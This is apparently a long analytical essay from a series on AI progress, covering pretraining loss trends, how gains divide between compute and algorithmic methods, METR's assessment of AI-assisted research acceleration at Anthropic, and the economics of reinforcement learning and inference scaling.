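The rest of the series offers sceptics considerable evidence. Zvi points out that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. So those who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled were right about OpenAI at the time.

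They were wrong if they thought the models had stalled with it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December 2026 and published his own company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese technology site gives the figures for OpenAI's models in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

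| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

The GPT-4.5 row is the useful one for judging the effect of pretraining because, like GPT-4o, the model answered without a long chain of reasoning first. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was ten points higher. Some of that gain may be due to newer post-training, since GPT-4.5 came out nine months later, but it is consistent with the idea that improving the base model improves the final model. However, o1 had already gained 15 points with no improvement in the base model, which is a reason OpenAI might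 have lost interest in larger models for a while.

### The sudden fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data points for OpenAI's models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. They find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and just under one at the later rate.

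Raschka reads the chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued and was just boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention. That seems to overstate the progress in 2023–2025, when the line was close to flat, but his claim is better supported for 2026.

The steep part of the curve is limited evidence because it covers less than a year and contains only a handful of models. The horizontal axis is mainly release date, which depends on when a company chooses to release a model, so several years of work can show up as one abrupt drop. According to Zvi, OpenAI also admits that the amount of held-out text is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

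A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the comparison between GPT-4 and its successors. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a worry that the published figures may not correct for this. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict and the average rises, even for a model that predicts the code as a whole equally well. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 in the old units, and a large part of the apparent plateau would disappear. The switch wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

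The choice of test text also matters, because a developer that trains on more code will usually get lower loss on code, whether or not the model has become smarter in general. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. It chose its own codebase because its researchers rely most on those results. A second curve for ordinary prose would have been very helpful to outsiders.

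The floor is also unknown, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 closes a quarter of the gap to the floor if the floor is 0.3, but nearly half if it is 0.6. In the worked example, tenfold compute closed 30% of the gap. At that rate, the improvement corresponds to about 6 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3 and about 75 times if it is 0.6. Pachocki adds that progress in loss will appear to slow near the floor, while each small gain will bring a larger leap in intelligence. That may be true, but it means he could read either a steep or a flat curve as good news for pretraining.

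The acceleration still seems real despite these doubts. The drop is large compared with everything before it, the mathematical results arrived at about the same time, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep the numbers secret. The exact slope is much less reliable and isn't a sound basis for forecasting 2028.

### Did the models get bigger?

Loss can fall without a larger model. In the scaling law, it falls with more parameters or more tokens, and better data or a better architecture can shrink A and B without extra compute. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and in smaller part to automation, and says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. It doesn't say how much of the main share came from research and how much from compute, which is what the dispute about scale is about.

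The best reconstruction from public information is gw's. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, right at the bend in METR's chart. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have produced the drop by fixing its pretraining, applying two years of ordinary human research, and then using computing capacity built up in the meantime for a few successively larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know this, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

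The data give some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up. By Zvi's reading, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 improvement only returned OpenAI to the level its largest model had reached in early 2025. If gw is right, the recent pace combines a one-time recovery with any gains from the new runs, and it should slow once the backlog of ideas and chips runs out. That account would also mean that scaling up still worked when OpenAI eventually did it.

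OpenAI published its loss series without parameter counts, token counts or training compute, and the leading closed developers do not disclose such figures. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would largely show where the improvement came from. It came from more compute if the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, and from data and methods if they lie well below it.

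IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The leaked details of GPT-4's training imply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than about five times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If training compute had followed the long-run trend of at least fourfold growth a year, it would have grown more than 60-fold in three years.

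This is surprising from a company whose chief executive wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and it is probably the best evidence for the view that progress no longer depends mainly on larger runs. But "most" allows for one or two flagship models well above the line, which could help train the smaller ones through distillation or synthetic data. The figure also excludes the compute Anthropic used for experiments.

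### If pretraining had stood still

From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI came close to accidentally testing what happens when pretraining is frozen. Apart from GPT-4.5, its base models' loss barely changed, while everything else kept improving. On that evidence, freezing pretraining slows progress surprisingly little. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* even finds that progress on several measures sped up during this period, around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Progress there followed a single straight line, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on that kind of setting.

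The freeze was imperfect because total compute kept growing. OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning, for reasoning before each answer and presumably for experiments. The gains may also have been large because they were the first ones. When o1 appeared, developers had hardly begun to draw out what a model at 0.90 could do, so a second freeze of the same length might slow progress much more than the first did.

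Raschka, like Pachocki, thinks the later stages of training draw out what pretraining has put into the model. If they are right, those stages can keep improving for years on a fixed base model, but they can only draw on what that base contains. OpenAI's experience with mathematics fits this view. Its models attempted open problems for more than a year while reasoning progressed rapidly, but the groundbreaking results came only with the better base model. If OpenAI had frozen pretraining loss at GPT-4's level, its models might have done almost as well on most tasks but achieved almost none of these mathematical results.

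The rough estimate from growth rates was that freezing training runs at today's size would remove about 40% to 60% of the yearly gain. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the share would be smaller for many commercial models, since Anthropic has been improving them with runs well short of the largest possible. The share could be larger for the next set of unexpected abilities, which Pachocki expects when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.70. Falling to that level from 0.76 would take almost three years at the pace of 2022–2025 and less than five months at the pace of 2026. How far a freeze would return OpenAI to the slower pace depends on how much of the 2026 acceleration came from bigger runs, and OpenAI hasn't published the split.

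## How much of past progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Outsiders have tried to divide the whole field's progress since 2012 between compute and methods. They start from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose that in one year a developer's training compute grows fivefold and its methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold (5 × 3), from 1 unit to 15. How much of that 14-unit rise came from each factor depends on which we count first. If we count compute first, it adds 4 units and better methods add 10. If we count methods first, they add 2 and compute adds 12.

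Logarithms remove the problem, because they turn the product into a sum:

log 15 = log 5 + log 3, or 1.18 = 0.70 + 0.48

Compute now accounts for 59% of the gain and methods for 41%, whichever comes first.

Researchers disagree much more about the efficiency figure than about the growth of training compute.

### The estimates and their spread

The figure of about threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They assembled 230 models, 103 of them transformers, and fitted a scaling law that also depends on time, so that a later model can reach the same loss with less compute. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, which is a gain of 2.83-fold a year and about 22,000-fold over about nine and a half years. Raw compute grew by roughly seven orders of magnitude over about the same period, so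 better methods account for 38% of the combined gain on a log scale.

If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, a regression on historical models can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias might shrink the total by about a factor of ten. That would leave about 2.2-fold a year.

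Other estimates, based on benchmark scores instead of loss, are higher. One is a gain of about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. Estimates of "catch-up" progress measure how much less compute a later developer needs to match a score that a frontier model has already reached. These are higher still, at 16- to 60-fold a year.

This is what each figure implies if compute grows fivefold a year:

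| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Methods' share of the gain, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, after a tenfold cut for bias | 2.2 | 33% |
| Ho and colleagues, as published | 2.8 | 39% |
| Benchmark-based | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 53% (0% to 71%) |
| Catch-up | 16 to 60 | 63% to 72% |

The benchmark-based range is so wide that methods could have contributed nothing or more than two thirds of the progress. Quoting the 6 without the range implies far more certainty than the estimate supports.

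The catch-up row doesn't really belong in this calculation, though people often include it. A developer who is catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models and knows that the target is reachable. The figure is therefore a good guide to how quickly an existing ability gets cheap, but a poor one to how fast the frontier would move if the largest runs stopped growing, because developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy.

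Estimates based on pretraining loss have the opposite fault, since they miss everything that happens after pretraining, including the extra compute used for reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described large gains from training models to reason (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). The best score on FrontierMath, a set of maths problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to about 25% since the start of the year. They judged that such gains had come largely without larger training runs.

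### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Splitting the gain between compute and better methods assumes that a method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption, and it appears to be false for the most important method.

The researchers first tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time (the optimiser, for example, or the way the network encodes word order) and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but combining the components gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. The researchers then added published estimates for sparse models, better datasets and better tokenizers, which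 they hadn't tested. That brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

The older design was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer arrived in 2017. The team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

C is training compute, 1.9 is the assumed minimum loss, and α sets how fast the loss approaches that minimum. α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a transformer without the main refinements made since 2017, and 0.093 for a modern transformer, so nearly all the difference in α came from the change of architecture.

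The transformer's advantage grows with compute because the slopes differ. To match a transformer that uses compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

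Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with 100 times the compute would use about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. The later "Chinchilla" rule increases both about tenfold. Choosing the wrong rule wastes little compute at moderate sizes, but the waste grows with the size of the run.

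Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their results to a large 2023 training run, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the better division of compute 3.7-fold and everything else they counted 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of it on a log scale, with the transformer alone at 72%. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, about 20% of their total, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to the same work. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of better methods gives only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have delivered in ten years.

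So much of what the accounts list under "better methods" exists only because training runs grew. If nobody had increased compute after 2012, the transformer would have been a modest improvement, and it isn't clear that anyone would have noticed how good it was. But better methods also make added compute more useful. A 10,000-fold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of a transformer's loss to 42% of its starting value, but an LSTM's only to 54%, so the transformer raised the return on the training chips bought since. The log-scale split credits this joint gain entirely to methods, but that is only an accounting convention.

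The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. In a series of sparse transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary dense transformers stays at twofold. A long record of rapid algorithmic progress relative to a 2012 design therefore doesn't guarantee any progress relative to the models that companies have now.

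The 88% figure is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and, by the usual rule, took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the result rests on a 65,000-fold extrapolation. If the true difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Developers have also spent years learning how to tune transformers at scale and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, and the team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in the team's sensitivity tests, so that conclusion is much more believable than the exact percentage.

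### How much should this change the estimates?

The historical rate of algorithmic progress includes gains that larger training runs made possible, so a forecast that assumes the same rate after compute stops growing will be too optimistic.

Davidson thinks the error is small, and uses invented numbers to illustrate why. Suppose the sparse design known as mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a 4-fold gain in a run of 10²⁵. A company that invents it when runs are the smaller size, but measures it only once they have reached the larger size, will record a 4-fold gain. It would have recorded about 1.1-fold if compute had stayed fixed. The distortion is huge when compute grows that much between invention and measurement.

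But companies probably measure progress over months, when compute grows much less. The correction in his one-year example is therefore modest, from about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, even though compute triples. The company gets 3.3 by asking how much compute last year's methods would need to match the new, larger model. It gets 2.5 by asking the same about a scaled-down version of the new model, trained on last year's compute.

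Davidson is surely right that a one-year comparison distorts far less than a ten-year one, but it is less clear that the remaining error is small. Going from 3.3 to 2.5 removes about a quarter of the gain on a log scale, the scale used in growth models. Central estimates of the return to research effort run from 1.2 to 1.9. Cutting them by a quarter would push the lowest below the 1 needed for self-accelerating progress and leave the highest well above it. Davidson made up the inputs, so this shows only that the correction could matter. The companies could settle the question by publishing the downscaled comparison, as he asks them to do.

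### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

Some better methods now come from AI systems that write code, run experiments and analyse results. Models may therefore be improving faster because researchers use earlier models to help build them, rather than because training runs are growing faster.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff assessed Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Zvi quotes their report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic showed METR the benchmark scores of unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

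METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also judges more broadly that the pace has roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They limit this claim to well-specified tasks.

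They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they guess, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They also think other causes played a large role in late 2025.

The finding is about the change in pace, so it doesn't show that compute now contributes little at Anthropic. If the earlier pace was 1, growing compute supplied 0.59 of it in the fivefold-and-threefold example. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, it still supplies 0.59, now out of a total of 1.9, or 31% of the present pace. Anthropic would lose at least that much if the growth stopped, and more if its new methods depend on scale.

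By the same arithmetic, AI accounts for a smaller share of the present pace than of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which is 38% of the present pace of 1.9. If the true acceleration were 1.3, AI would account for only 18% of the pace, and if it were 3, for 53%.

AI assistance also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on its own research, reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. New methods developed this way therefore depend partly on inference compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but how much the growth in research inference contributed remains open. AI assistance also complicates the debate over whether researchers can substitute for compute, because AI systems doing research use compute too.

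### How good is the evidence?

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would give away commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. That may be a good reason, but anyone trying to weigh compute against methods needs that information. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research and says it's hard to say exactly how much.

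METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also doesn't seem to have been seeking this result. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026), a review of Anthropic's February risk report, had already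 criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, which is a better question. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, the headcount answer implies that researchers think the agents multiply the work of the remaining 60% by about 1.7. These researchers work at a different company and were answering a hypothetical question, but 1.7 is much more consistent with a doubling of overall progress than 12 is.

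Other data from OpenAI suggest that AI agents contribute to research, but unevenly. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models. People remained central throughout. METR heard that at Anthropic, too, AI mostly assists researchers and rarely contributes on its own.

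The index may also exaggerate the acceleration because it favours tasks with easily checked answers, which recent training has improved most. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks in general have this fault, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much less progress on messy real work. METR lists the problem among its caveats and adds that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index could also underestimate the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

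A rival account is based on compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the length of task AI systems can complete has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before, and expects the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster growth to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small share of their budgets. A company that raises that share from 1% to 10% can multiply its reinforcement learning compute tenfold at little extra cost, but once the share is large, that compute can grow no faster than the budget as a whole. This plausibly explains the 2024 speed-up. It fits the later acceleration at Anthropic less well, since METR saw the company's compute figures and was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster.

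### The public index and the unreleased models

Progress across the industry looks steadier than progress at Anthropic. Epoch AI's index, which tracks the best publicly available model from any company, rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, at a nearly constant rate. If one of the leading companies had doubled its pace in late 2025, we might expect the index to have risen faster afterwards.

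Part of the explanation is that the two indices measure different things. Anthropic could speed up considerably while catching up with a rival without raising the industry's best score. METR's figure also covers only one company, and nobody has published a comparable internal assessment of the others. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 suggests that Anthropic may not have been the only company to speed up.

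Unreleased models account for another part. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had kept internal, so they could not appear in a public index. The report calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. A constant delay between training and release would shift the public curve to the right without changing its slope. But when progress has recently sped up, the public curve leaves out the steepest part, and it leaves out more if companies start holding models back for longer.

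Adding unreleased models changed the estimate only a little. The technical document that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models. The shape of the curve changed more. Zvi points out that with public models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the underlying rate had not changed. For example, if a company's score normally rises 8 points a year and one unusually good model adds 7 more, the company gains 15 points that year. That is about 1.9 times its usual pace, but the next year's gain could be 8 again. Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation because their scores continue along the steeper line.

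METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The disagreement between the indices should not last long. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4 or their successors and they score as well as METR's data imply, Anthropic's public scores should follow the steeper line. If those models also lead the industry, Epoch AI's index should bend upwards too. If the public line stays straight through 2027 even though the companies are releasing their best models, the acceleration was probably a one-time jump or one company catching up.

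## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the cost of inference

OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss because it had started using compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Neither requires a larger network, but their costs differ. Reinforcement learning is done once, during training, so a company can spread its cost over all its users. Longer reasoning uses more compute on every question, and someone has to pay for it each time.

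### Training on answers that a program can check

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) uses a typical set-up for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes 16 solutions to each maths problem, and a program scores them. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

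The team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with this training. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of the power law that describes pretraining:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the highest pass rate the model can reach. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from one to the other after 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It passes 40% of the problems at that point. A tenfold increase to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 16 points, bringing the pass rate to 56%, and another tenfold increase to 100,000 adds about 3 more, bringing it to just under 60%.

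The ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the network's last layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast the model approached the ceiling but barely moved the ceiling itself. A larger model also reached a higher ceiling, so what reinforcement learning can achieve depends at least partly on model scale.

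*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forecasts from these curves hold up well only to about twice the compute in maths, and are less reliable in coding and planning. Companies have been increasing compute in much bigger steps. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model.

### Thinking longer, or more than once

A chain of reasoning 30 times as long costs at least 30 times as much to generate. A model can also make many attempts in parallel. If the attempts are independent and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In practice the chance will be lower, because attempts by the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

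Someone then has to find the correct attempt, which is easy if a program can check the answers. Otherwise, the usual fallback is to take the most common answer, which would almost certainly fail here because the correct answer appears only 5% of the time.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have very different prospects as compute grows. His paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* begins with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised the model's score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning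 would take 10,000 times the compute.

A later OpenAI graph covering o1 to o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. With about ten times o1's reinforcement learning, o3 could match o1's scores using about a third of the tokens.

Ord compares Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When both wrote answers of the same length, the reasoning model did only a little better. Most of its advantage came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens. The extra training might have added only 1% to the cost of making such a model, but each answer cost 30 times as much when the model was run to get its best results.

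Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total compute used for training because companies started with so little of it. But a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggests that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large, and each further tenfold increase makes it nearly ten times as large again.

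Ord then estimates the compute needed to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take about 100 times the pretraining compute. He relies on two estimates that the same gain would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, or a million times the compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five data centres as big as the existing one, and using five years of the world's electricity. He allows for another jump or two from scaling reinforcement learning 10 or 100 times further, but after that he thinks progress from compute has to come mostly from longer reasoning, which in his view gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

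### The replies

The million-fold figure is the least certain part because it combines two rough exchange rates. One of the two estimates behind the first rate comes from a study of board games. If a GPT-sized jump were worth 100 times the inference compute instead of 1,000, the figure would drop to 10,000.

The 10,000-fold figure is better supported, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data are still thin. They are a few slopes that Ord read off one company's charts. Epoch AI also objects that the o1 graphs have no numbers on the compute axis. That objection is weaker, because Ord found a later version that shows the relative scale. The stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older, widely used one,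 though the experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total cost.

Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models use longer outputs, but doubts that the resulting costs will last. In April 2025, the small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. At the fastest rate Epoch AI considers, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

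Ord's own figures support this reply. If o3 can match o1 with a third of the tokens, more reinforcement learning has cut the cost of reaching a given score. A developer can use the improvement to raise the model's score or lower its price.

Some direct evidence also weighs against the claim that the gains come mostly through longer reasoning. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast benchmark scores rose over time, then how fast they rose with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, holding cost constant halved the measured rate of progress. It made much less difference on AIME, the competition Ord's estimate is based on, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved AIME and SWE-bench results without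 directly making the model more expensive to use. The SWE-bench sample had only 21 data points, so the AIME result is stronger evidence.

Even so, falling prices only partly address Ord's concern. They make last year's abilities cheap, but anyone who wants the newest ability still pays its launch price. If every advance needs longer reasoning than the one before, the newest abilities will always be expensive, even as each particular task gets cheaper over time.

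Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether longer outputs are a bad sign. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than fixing one bug, and it takes a human programmer more hours too. We should worry instead if the AI's cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same job. Redwood Research suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from AI completing longer tasks at a similar share of human cost, but this is a hypothesis, illustrated with invented data.

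Figures that Ord gives elsewhere allow a crude check. Over seven years, the number of tokens that models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, while the tasks went from a few seconds of human work to a few hours. If three seconds became three hours, the tasks grew 3,600-fold and the tokens per hour of human work grew about 28-fold. The models also had 4,000 times as many parameters. These figures favour Ord's view of the direction of change. But GPT-2 cost almost nothing to run, so the cost of AI as a share of the cost of human work could rise enormously and still leave AI far cheaper than a person.

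### How the argument has held up in 2026

Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, so that only longer reasoning was left to scale. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 undermine this assumption. Loss began to fall steeply in February, which gave the company a better base model for reasoning, whether the improvement came from bigger runs or better methods.

His forecast about reinforcement learning is harder to check, because the leading companies haven't published the relevant training curves for their 2026 models. Epoch AI's public index kept rising at about 14 points a year until September, so if returns from reinforcement learning did weaken, they did not slow the industry as a whole. Better base models could have hidden the effect. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If that figure includes reinforcement learning, Anthropic improved those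 models without anything like the enormous increases in compute in Ord's calculation. That would fit both Ord's view that brute force is too expensive and Epoch AI's view that better methods would make it unnecessary.

It is also unclear how far training on checkable problems helps with other work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI developer Zyphra, says that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He thinks it unlikely that models will excel at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment and still disappoint outside it. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own real work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A considerable gap therefore remains, though this result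 doesn't show whether it is closing.

### A large model that answers briefly against a small one that reasons

Whether it is cheaper to put compute into training or into reasoning depends heavily on how many questions the model will answer. Take two invented models that give equally good answers:

- The large model has 500 billion active parameters and a training set of 20 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It answers in 500 tokens, which takes 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
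- The small model has 50 billion active parameters and the same training set. Pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10²⁴, for a total of 10²⁵. It reasons for 15,000 tokens, 30 times as many, which takes 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

The small model saves 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training but uses 10¹⁵ more on each query, so it uses less compute in total for the first 50 billion queries.

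| Queries | Large model, total FLOP | Small model, total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.05 × 10²⁵ | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 billion | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.51 × 10²⁷ |

A specialist tool with a billion queries in its lifetime should use the small model, which needs less than a fifth of the large model's compute. A product with a billion queries a day would pass the break-even point in 50 days, and after a trillion queries the small model would have used 2.7 times as much compute as the large one. For mass-market products, then, the burden that Ord describes is a reason to build bigger models.

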